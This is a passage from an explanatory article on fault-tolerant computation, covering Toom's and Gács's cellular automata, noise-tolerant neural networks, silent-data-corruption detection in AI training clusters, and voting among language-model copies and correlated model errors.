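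In two dimensions, a rule by the mathematician Andrei Toom can preserve a single bit. Each cell takes the majority value among its northern, south-western and south-eastern neighbours. If a patch of cells has the wrong value, this lopsided choice of neighbours makes the patch shrink from one side until it disappears. A symmetrical vote may not do this, since a cell on a straight edge of the patch has about as many neighbours inside the patch as outside it.

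Gács and a colleague used Toom's rule to design a reliable three-dimensional computer. They replaced each cell of a one-dimensional computer with a two-dimensional sheet of identical cells. Toom's rule corrects errors within each sheet, and then the computing rule acts from sheet to sheet. Gács called this the simplest design for reliable computation so far. A physical version can't work at arbitrary size, however, because erasing errors produces heat, and the cells in the middle of a solid block can't get rid of it.

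One-dimensional machines can't use Toom's rule. If a row of cells contains a long stretch of 1s among 0s, the cells near a boundary don't contain enough information to determine whether the 1s or the 0s are the damage. Gács solved this with a hierarchy, in which cells form groups called colonies and each colony runs a program that makes it behave like one large cell. The large cells form colonies of their own, and so on. Each level corrects isolated errors in the level below, so damage at the higher level requires at least two separate faults close together. If faults at one level have probability ε, faults at the next have a probability of roughly ε². A probability of one in a million becomes about one in a trillion at the next level, and one in 10^24 at the level after that.

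The colonies exist only as patterns in the states of the cells, so faults can damage their boundaries, their clocks and the program they run. Gács describes this organization as "just as perishable as the rest of information". The program therefore includes instructions for its own repair. Cells that no longer belong to a complete colony die, and neighbouring colonies grow into the gap. Gács went well beyond von Neumann, because in his design unreliable parts maintain even the structure that corrects errors.

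Faults may change what a cell contains, but the theory still assumes that they can't change the rule by which it updates. Gács thought of such a system as a "computing crystal", a material whose behaviour is fixed by physical law. He noted that a cell made of transistors would be a poor substitute, because one broken transistor could put it into a state that the rule doesn't cover. The assumption of a fixed rule also matters when people use such theorems to argue that an AI system could keep its goals indefinitely, because a system that rewrites itself may change its own rule.

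These constructions are existence proofs, and nobody has proposed them as product designs. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami, 2024) reports that the one-dimensional automaton is so large and complicated that very few people have managed to simulate or analyse it. Gács's proof requires the probability of a fault to be small, so the paper overstates the result when it describes the automaton as stable against any amount of noise.

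### Does this work for neural networks?

The gates above output a 0 or a 1, whereas a neuron in a neural network can output a continuous range of values. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (2022; revised version in *Physical Review E*, 2024), Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues asked whether unreliable neurons can also compute with any desired reliability. They assumed that each neuron's output has random noise added to it, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that each connection between neurons fails with probability p, in which case it transmits a zero.

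Repetition handles failed connections well. If three copies of a neuron should give the same number and one of them gives zero, the median of the three is still correct. Zlokapa and colleagues applied this method at several levels, much as von Neumann did with majority gates, and found that it works as long as fewer than about 3.7% of neurons fail.

Repetition is an inefficient way to reduce continuous noise. Averaging N noisy copies reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so making it 1,000 times smaller takes a million copies. But the error rate of a majority vote on bits falls exponentially with the number of copies, because rounding each answer to 0 or 1 removes small deviations, while an average keeps part of every deviation.

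The solution comes from grid cells, neurons in the brains of rats and other mammals that fire at regularly spaced positions as the animal moves around. Different groups of grid cells have different spacings. One group alone can't identify the animal's location, because its pattern repeats, but the groups together can. The grid code works somewhat like remainders in arithmetic. Each number from 0 to 14 can be represented by its remainders after division by 3, 5, 7 and 11, so 8 becomes 2, 3, 1, 8. Any two numbers in this range have at most one remainder in common. If noise changes one of the four remainders, 8 still matches the other three, and no other number matches more than two.

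The network represents each remainder as a continuous quantity called a phase, and noise shifts every phase a little. For each possible value, a decoder adds up how well that value agrees with the phases. The total for the correct value grows in proportion to the number of phases, but the random part of the total grows only with the square root of that number, so with enough phases the correct value almost always has the highest total.

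Zlokapa and colleagues replace each neuron of the intended network with a group of unreliable neurons. The group combines the encoded inputs, and then a decoder picks the most likely value, which removes the accumulated noise. An encoder applies the neuron's function and turns the result back into phases. The neurons in the decoder and encoder are noisy too. Because the grid code can't reliably correct failed connections, the researchers use these groups to build logic gates and protect the gates with an older repetition scheme, which tolerates gates that are wrong up to about 9% of the time.

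They conclude that both kinds of fault have thresholds. Below these thresholds, unreliable neurons can compute any logical formula of N gates with an error probability of at most ε, using a number of neurons proportional to N log(N/ε). This is the same kind of growth as von Neumann's w log w. In simulations, a network that multiplies two-bit numbers needed about as many neurons as the theory predicts.

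Zlokapa and colleagues also estimated whether real neurons are reliable enough for fault-tolerant computation. With ten spacings and 3,000 copies of each, which is realistic for a mammal, the fault-tolerant region extends to noise of about 1.4 and to a connection failure rate of about 70%. They estimate the biological values at about 0.5 for noise, which is as large as the average signal, and 50% for failures. These estimates don't show that brains compute this way, and the researchers say experiments are needed to find out. Grid cells are known to store positions, but it is a further assumption that the cortex uses the code for logic.

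Later papers have extended these results to other networks and faults. *Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that redundancy lets a network of spiking neurons match a perfectly reliable one even though some of its neurons and connections have permanently failed. In that model, all the failures occur before the computation begins.

*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) includes a guarantee that doesn't involve probability. Each neuron in the paper's network adds up whole numbers and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If every disturbance to a total is smaller than one half, every neuron gives the correct output, even if the disturbances aren't independent. Replicating every neuron lets the network withstand larger disturbances. But the guarantee holds only if the disturbances never exceed a fixed limit, and one flipped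 exponent bit in an AI chip can change a number by a factor of billions.

### Which assumptions does a real AI system meet?

All these constructions need a gap between one correct value and the next, so that a circuit can round small errors away. Zlokapa and colleagues illustrate this with a logic gate whose signals are −1 and 1. A version that first rounds its inputs to −1 or 1 can compute reliably with noise up to about 0.74, while a version that works directly with the noisy values can do so only up to about 0.34. Between about 0.34 and 0.39, the second version can still clean up a stored signal but can't compute with it. AI chips have the required gaps because they store every number as bits, but the answers that users see don't. If a summary is slightly misleading, for example, there is no nearest correct summary to round it to.

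The errors must also be mostly independent. Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume that every part has the same constant failure rate, since a part may fail more often with certain inputs or as it ages. The faulty GPU that made mistakes only for certain ranges of inputs is such a part. Two GPUs with the same defect could give the same wrong product and outvote a healthy one. Von Neumann mentioned a weaker assumption, which lets failures depend on one another as long as each part's chance of failing stays below a limit in every situation, but his calculations use the simpler one. Software bugs violate even the weaker assumption, because every copy of a program shares them. Different AI models can also make the same mistakes, so a model checking another may miss its errors.

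The error rate also has to be below the threshold and stay there as the system grows. Chips meet this condition easily, since their failure rates are far below all the limits above. It is less clear how to define an error rate for the system as a whole. A model that gives a false answer to one question in ten does not have an independent 10% chance of error each time it is asked the same question. It may get some questions right every time and others wrong every time.

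Gács's proofs also require faults to be transient, whereas most of the GPU faults engineers have traced were lasting defects. This is probably the least serious of the gaps between theory and practice, because a permanently broken wire in a large bundle adds only one bad vote, and engineers can remove a defective GPU once they find it. Gács expected many of the techniques to carry over to permanent faults, although researchers had not studied that case as generally.

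Finally, the theory assumes that someone knows which function the system should compute. Von Neumann starts from a network that would give the right result if its parts were perfect, and Zlokapa and colleagues start from a logical formula. An error is then any departure from that network or formula. Such a standard exists for a multiplier but not for most questions put to a chatbot. If the trained model is used as the standard, and its weights produce the wrong date for the tax return, "31 March", a fault-tolerant version would give that date more reliably.

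## Which protections do AI clusters use, and what does each one miss?

Operators of AI clusters use protections that need fewer resources than copying every gate thousands of times. Most of these protections compare two things that should agree, so they miss any error that leaves the two in agreement.

### Memory and network checks

Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit because its check bits cover overlapping groups. Suppose the data bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The memory puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and uses positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

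| Check bit | Positions in its group | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 |

The stored word is 0110011. If the bit in position 6 flips, the group for check bit 1 still has an even number of 1s, but the groups for check bits 2 and 4 now have an odd number. Adding 2 and 4 gives the position of the error, so the memory flips bit 6 back. One more check bit, covering the whole word, makes it possible to distinguish two flips from one. However, three flips can look like one, and the memory may then change a correct bit and pass on wrong data without raising an alarm. Server memory typically uses eight check bits for every 64 bits of data.

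If a chip wrongly calculates 9 × 9 = 80, the memory simply adds check bits that match 80.

Network equipment protects data in transit with a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from a packet's contents and sends with it. The receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the receiver discards the packet and the sender transmits it again. A randomly garbled packet has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching a 32-bit checksum. Ma and colleagues relied on such protection when they compared faulty nodes with healthy ones, because they had to assume that sending the numbers between nodes didn't change them.

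But averaging gradients involves arithmetic between transmissions. A GPU may receive a partial sum, add its own gradient and send the new sum on with a new checksum. If the GPU adds wrongly, the new checksum matches the wrong sum, so the check doesn't detect the error.

### Testing, replacing and comparing nodes

Operators use health tests to find chips that compute wrongly. The cloud provider that supplied the faulty nodes to Ma and colleagues runs stress tests of arithmetic and communication on each newly installed node, then a small training job whose results have to match precomputed values. The provider tests the node again when a customer returns it, but can't test it while the customer is using it, and a large training run can last for months.

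A test finds a defect only if the defect causes an error during the test. Estimates of how often this happens differ even within ByteDance. Lei and colleagues say that offline diagnostic tools catch about 70% of faulty GPUs, though finding a single one can take more than eight hours. Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic tests, such as long loops of matrix multiplication, miss more than 60%, though the two figures may refer to different tests. Zheng and colleagues also found that the circuits for complex mathematical functions fail more often than those for matrix multiplication, so a test that mostly multiplies matrices concentrates on the circuits that fail less often. They exposed ten of their 23 defective GPUs with stress tests based on real training work, and the other 13 were found only when they disrupted training jobs.

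A node can also give correct results too slowly. According to *GUARD*, which describes a system for finding such nodes, the usual health tests often miss them because they mainly check whether the hardware works correctly. One slow node can delay a whole job because the replicas must wait for each other before averaging their gradients.

Once operators know which node is faulty, they can replace it with a spare. If a node fails every three hours and each repair takes a day, eight nodes will be out of service on average. Failures sometimes come close together, so operators would need about 15 spares to have enough 99% of the time. Spares don't help with a faulty node that nobody has identified, and a spare may itself have a silent defect.

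Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to identify faulty GPUs. After something suspicious happens in a training run, SDCHunter splits the cluster between two copies of the job and gives both the same text. It then compares short fingerprints of the numbers that each copy passes from one group of layers to the next. This comparison slows training by about 3%. When the fingerprints differ, operators remove the suspect machines and restart the job. SDCHunter then replays the faulty step on those machines and on a healthy group, and traces the first difference to a particular GPU. It has resolved 40 incidents at ByteDance.

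The method requires training to be exactly repeatable, but ByteDance measured no slowdown from this. Rare errors are a bigger problem. Zheng and colleagues estimate that with an older replay method, finding a GPU that errs in one replay out of 10,000 would take almost three times as much computing as the whole training run.

Ma and colleagues suggest checking continuously instead, with an extra replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step and compares the gradients. If the extra replica checked 1,000 replicas in turn, it would take at most 1,000 steps to catch a GPU that made an error at every step, but about 100,000 steps on average to catch one that erred on 1% of steps. Like any comparison between two runs, this would miss a software bug that affects both.

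### How often should a training run save its work?

Checkpoints let operators recover without knowing what went wrong. Saving too often wastes time on writing, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let *C* be the time it takes to write a checkpoint, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the training time between checkpoints. Writing then costs a share *C*/*T* of the training time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys *T*/2 of work, and this happens once every *M*:

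share of time lost ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where a small change in *T* affects both terms equally, which is where C/T² = 1/(2M). Solving for *T* gives:

T = √(2 × C × M)

If writing a checkpoint takes 60 seconds and failures come every three hours (10,800 seconds), the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 60 × 10,800) ≈ 1,138 seconds, or about 19 minutes. Three hours is close to the 2.78 hours between failures that *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites for Meta's Llama 3 cluster of 16,000 GPUs.

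At this interval, the job loses about 10.5% of its time, half to writing checkpoints and half to repeating work, plus the time it takes to restart. With the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 29 minutes. The best interval would then be under eight minutes, and the job would lose roughly a quarter of its time. On the smaller cluster, writing each checkpoint in five seconds would reduce the loss to about 3%.

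The formula assumes that operators notice a failure at once, which is true of crashes but not of silent corruption. If a GPU corrupts the weights and nobody notices for a week, a system that saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes will have saved the corruption about 500 times, and restoring the latest checkpoint will restore the corruption too. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly affects the loss only once in 10,000 steps would spoil ten or more checkpoints. Operators can keep older checkpoints, but they need to know when the corruption began. They may not be able to tell from the loss, which can stay normal while the weights drift.

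### Checking a matrix multiplication with a sum

Engineers could avoid saving corrupted weights if they caught each error as it happened. In 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a cheap way to do this for matrix multiplication, called algorithm-based fault tolerance. Take this product:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]  A × B = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The columns of the product add up to 62 and 72. We can also get these sums without using the product. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. If a faulty chip returns 51 instead of 50, the second column of the product adds up to 73 instead of 72, so it must contain an error.

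The system checks the rows the same way. They should add up to 41 and 93, but the second now adds up to 94. The entry in the second row and second column is therefore 1 too high, and the system can correct it to 50. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, checking the columns takes only one multiplication for every 4,096 needed to compute the product.

The check can't detect errors in its own inputs. If the 4 in A had already turned into a 5, both calculations would use the 5 and agree.

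Rounding causes a more serious difficulty. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a column of the product should contain 100.4, 200.4 and 300.4. It stores 100, 200 and 300, which add up to 600. The separately calculated sum is 601.2, which it rounds to 601. The two sums differ by 1 although nothing is wrong. Each of the three entries can be off by as much as 0.5, and so can the separate sum, so the check needs a tolerance of 2 to avoid false alarms. Suppose a fault then changes the 100 to 101. The column now adds up to 601, which matches the separate sum exactly, so the check misses the fault. It would still detect a change from 100 to 110.

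The standard tolerance for real chips is proportional to *k* × *u*, where *k* is the number of products in each sum and *u* is the relative gap between neighbouring numbers in the number format. Its derivation requires *k* × *u* to be at most 0.01. When *k* is 4,096, *k* × *u* is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for bfloat16, so the rule isn't valid for bfloat16, the format that most training uses.

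Ma and colleagues therefore tested the method with 32-bit numbers on an eight-layer model. It raised frequent alarms on only one of their fifteen faulty nodes, Node 14, and few or none on the others. When they tried it in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy nodes.

Ma and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The errors may have been smaller than the check's tolerance, or the check may have slowed the chips down, which seems to make errors rarer. The errors may also have occurred outside matrix multiplication, which is how Altenbernd and colleagues interpret the result. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because Ma and colleagues report how many alarms the check raised but not how many errors occurred while it was running.

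Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, replaced the theoretical tolerance with a measured one. He ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications in bfloat16 on one GPU, recorded how far the sums normally differ, and set a limit that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped single bits in the results:

| Bit that flips | Flips detected |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 |
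| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

Flipping two or four of the lowest bits at once made no difference. Before collecting any data, Khosla set a target of catching 90% of exponent flips, but the check caught 76%. Even one false alarm per million multiplications may be too many for a large cluster. If each of 10,000 GPUs did 1,000 multiplications per training step, the cluster would have about ten false alarms every step.

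A later system by Lei and colleagues repeats the calculation before treating an alarm as a fault. Modern GPUs add up products at higher precision than they store them, and the system uses this to make rounding errors easier to tell apart from faults. When the sums disagree, it saves what it needs to repeat the calculation, waits until the GPU is idle, and compares the old and new results bit by bit. Training also often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them for the backward pass, so the system checks that both versions match.

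This system found the 18 incidents at ByteDance and slowed training by only 0.86%. At least one of the faults was in matrix multiplication, so Ma and colleagues' result doesn't show that sums are useless against real defects. But the ByteDance total includes incidents found by comparing repeated work, and nobody knows how many errors both methods missed.

*Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) claims that its method detected and corrected 100% of six types of corruption. But the six types are the paper's own, and real faults may not fit any of them. Such a method is also hard to apply in practice because, as *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out, most of the multiplications in training run inside chip vendors' closed software, which an outside checker can't modify.

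### Catching only the errors that matter

Since many errors do no harm, Altenbernd and colleagues look for harmful changes to the weights instead of wrong numbers. At every step their detector measures the typical size of the optimizer's changes in whichever group of weights is changing most. It raises an alarm when this update size jumps:

change in update size > μ / (α × √(rise in gradient size))

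Here μ is the average change during the early steps of training, and α, set to 0.05, controls the detector's sensitivity. The limit is 10μ if the size of the gradient rises by 4, and 2μ if it rises by 100. An infinite or undefined gradient always raises an alarm. After an alarm, the system discards the step and recomputes it.

They tried this on three models, training each for 10,000 steps on a single GPU. Faults struck once every 100 steps on average and lasted up to five steps. The final losses were:

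| Model size (weights) | No faults | Faults, no protection | Faults, with steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without protection, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The detector slowed training by about 1% and gave no false alarms in the fault-free runs. However, Altenbernd and colleagues had chosen the calculations where faults did the most damage. They also switched the faults off while the system repeated a step, whereas a GPU with a lasting defect might get the step wrong again.

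Xia and colleagues compared this detector with their own system, TrainSDC, and the detector did less well. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the detector reduced the damage from small faults by only about a third and slowed training by 12%. Their training steps were smaller, which may explain part of the larger slowdown, and they used different faults.

The first of TrainSDC's three parts protects the query and key values, the most vulnerable part of the forward pass. Errors there are hard to notice later because the next step, which turns query-key comparisons into proportions, hides most of the change. TrainSDC therefore calculates these values twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results.

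The second part monitors the rest of the forward pass. In a few layers, it measures how much the numbers grow or shrink when a layer adds its result to its input. All replicas have the same weights, so this change should be similar on all of them, and TrainSDC raises an alarm if one replica differs too much from the others. The system repeats the step after either alarm.

The third part makes errors in the backward pass less harmful without detecting them. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 32,768 (2^15) before the backward pass, which scales every gradient by the same factor, and divides the gradients by that factor before the optimizer uses them. For example, a gradient of about one millionth (2^−20) has the exponent bits 01101011 in bfloat16, and flipping bit 4 from 0 to 1 would multiply it by 65,536. After scaling, the exponent bits are 01111010, so flipping bit 4 would instead divide the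 gradient by 65,536, which does much less harm. The highest exponent bit is still 0, so flipping it would still produce an enormous number.

Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on the Llama model and on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, using six GPUs. It slowed training by 1.65% and 6.76% respectively. It caught every fault they injected directly into the query and key calculations, but many of the other forward faults got through:

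| Numbers corrupted per fault | Forward faults caught, Llama | Forward faults caught, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The missed faults seem to have done little harm. With 10 corrupted numbers per fault, the unprotected models finished with a loss about 0.02 above normal, while the protected ones finished within 0.0001 of normal. With 100,000 per fault, unprotected training broke down, and the protected models finished within 0.001 of normal. The protection raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

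These tests used only transient faults, so the second calculation was always correct. A GPU with a lasting defect, like those at ByteDance, might produce the same wrong result twice, giving matching fingerprints.

### Why is a check on the final result still necessary?

Each of these protections covers part of the path from input to result, and errors can enter between the parts. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, 1984) describes this problem, using as its main example a file copied from one computer to another. Even if the network delivers every packet correctly, a disk can misread the file or a program can corrupt it in memory. To be sure the copy is right, the receiving computer has to read the copy back from its disk and compare the checksum with the original's.

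"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that used a checksum on every link. One of the computers that passed packets between links swapped two bytes about once per million while copying data internally. The checksums didn't catch the error because the computer calculated the outgoing checksum after the swap. Programmers had assumed that the network was reliable, and some of their operating system's source files were damaged before anyone noticed. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printouts.

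The lower checks still save work. Suppose a file takes 1,000 packets and the network damages 1% of them. Without packet checksums, the file would arrive intact only about once in 23,000 attempts. Packet checksums let the sender resend only the damaged packets, about ten in this case, and the final comparison will then nearly always succeed.

For the assistant that adds up invoices, a check on the final result would compare the total in the email with the invoices. Memory codes, packet checksums and replays could all work correctly while the assistant added up the wrong month's invoices, or while a serving bug like Anthropic's removed the best token. A copied file is easier to check because it can be compared with the original, whereas most questions to a chatbot come with no correct answer to compare against.

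The table shows how well each protection covers four kinds of failure. None of the protections would correct a false answer from a system whose hardware and software work as designed.

| Protection | Data damaged in storage or transit | Chip computes a wrong number | Node stops | Same software bug on every machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Repairs one flipped bit per word in memory, detects two | No | No | No |
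| Packet checksum | Detects damage in transit, and the sender resends | No | No | No |
| Health test | Finds parts that fail during the test | Finds some lasting defects | Yes | Only if the expected values came from correct software |
| Spare node | Replaces a node known to be faulty | Replaces a node known to be faulty | Replaces it | No |
| Checkpoint | Undoes the damage if an earlier clean copy exists | Undoes the damage if an earlier clean copy exists | Saves all but the latest work | Undoes damage to the weights if a copy predates the bug |
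| Replay on healthy hardware | Detects damage that affects only one run | Detects errors that recur during the replay | No | No |
| Checksummed multiplication | Not if the inputs were already wrong | Detects large errors in matrix multiplication | No | No |
| Update monitor of Altenbernd and colleagues | Only if it causes an unusual update | Detects errors that cause an unusual update | No | No |
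| TrainSDC | Not designed for this | Detects transient query and key errors and many other large ones | No | No |

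## Can copies and checkers correct what a network says and does?

Copies or checkers may still be able to correct a false answer from sound hardware and software if they examine the answer itself. This matters most in long tasks, where even a small error rate per step can make failure likely. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step spoils the task. If errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 37%. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million steps.

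This is too pessimistic for an agent that notices some of its mistakes and goes back, but too optimistic when one mistake makes others more likely, for instance because the wrong text stays in the model's input.

### Voting on a million small steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a language model through more than a million steps without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that had to write out the whole solution rarely managed more than five or six disks.

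MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The call contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then starts the next move from that answer.

Suppose there are only two candidate answers and each vote is right with probability *p*. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Reversing every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so these are also the odds that the right answer wins. As a probability:

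chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 9, the odds are 9^9, or about 387 million to one. The table shows what this means for a million steps if the model is right 90% of the time:

| Required lead | Average votes per step | Chance of any error in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | Almost certain |
| 7 | 8.7 | 19% |
| 9 | 11.2 | 0.26% |
| 11 | 13.7 | 0.003% |

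A task ten times as long needs a lead only about one vote larger. The number of votes per step therefore grows with the logarithm of the task's length, as the redundancy does in von Neumann's circuits.

The system has to vote on each step for this to work. If each copy instead wrote out 1,000 steps before voting, at 99% accuracy per step, the system would need to generate about 23,000 solutions, on average, to get one correct vote. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per vote.

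MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was wrong on the order of once in 1,000 steps when its answers were of normal length. At that error rate, a lead of three votes was enough to accept an answer. MAKER also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. In the full run, MAKER made every move correctly, although one step took 18 rounds of voting.

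The task already met many of the conditions that voting needs. Every prompt included the strategy, so the model never had to plan. The puzzle consists of single moves, and the strategy allows only one correct move from each position, so the software could compare votes by looking for exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, and say they were testing whether models can carry out a long plan rather than make one. They have also let the model itself split up multiplications of large numbers, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

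Part of the invoice task resembles the puzzle, because adding up a column splits into small sums that each have one right answer. But deciding whether a disputed invoice belongs in the total is a single judgement, and the model may well get it wrong more often than not. In that case, voting makes a wrong result more likely. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and there is only one rival answer, requiring a lead of nine votes reduces the right answer's chance of winning to 2.5%.

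Anders Sandberg, a futurist and philosopher, is more optimistic, suggesting in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* that AI may have a reliability threshold like the one von Neumann found for circuits. He thinks AI might cross it within a few years, though he says nobody knows where it is. MAKER's results on one puzzle support the idea, but a general assistant has no single error rate to compare with a threshold.

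### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The voting formula treats every vote as independent. Software engineers once hoped N-version programming would provide similar independence. In this method, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

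Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 127 such tests.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programmers at both universities contributed to the shared faults, so the faults didn't come from one teacher or one group of friends.

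Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests.

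| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |

Most of the agents' shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they should have found the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the first circle is far larger than the second. Programs written by different agents in different languages had this fault.

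Even so, Ron and colleagues argue that voting is worthwhile. When they combined the programs in every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. That average is a little misleading, because a single bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting removed the unusual mistakes, but about a third of the groups still failed on some tests because of a mistake that several programs shared. Those groups failed on 416 tests on average and never on more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same tests.

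*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, so independent failures would have raised the average to roughly 95%. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

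It is harder to show by testing that programs don't fail together than to show that they do. To be 95% confident that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs, testers would need about three billion runs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be this reliable.

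### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Most questions people ask an assistant don't call for a program, so it also matters whether models give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choices. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

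Part of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that raw agreement depends on how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. A trick question would mislead even quite different models. The cause of the agreement matters to anyone studying how alike the models are, but it doesn't change the result of the vote, which is still wrong.

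A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here *N* is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies competition mathematics, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even a million attempts would be worth only 3.3. The paper also reports that an obvious remedy, telling each copy to use a different reasoning strategy, didn't work.

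The correlation can be much higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent ones, and thirty from different models were worth about 1.65.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. For each pair of voters, they estimated the correlation between the hidden scores that would explain their votes. The correlation was about 0.6 between models from different families and had a median of 1.00 between repeated samples from the same model, so asking the same model again usually provided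 no independent check.

They also calculate the error rate of a majority vote with an unlimited number of voters:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

*p* is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is now the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority is still wrong about 14% of the time, whereas independent voters would bring this down to zero. The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, which real models aren't, but it shows how a common-cause floor arises even without a single shared bug.

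MAKER also sampled one model repeatedly, but its results probably differed because its model made a different kind of mistake. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. The model could apply the strategy but made occasional mistakes, so another attempt was usually right. A model that has learned a false fact will tend to repeat it. If the assistant has learned "31 March" as the deadline for the tax return, a vote among nine copies will mostly remove the occasional correct answer.

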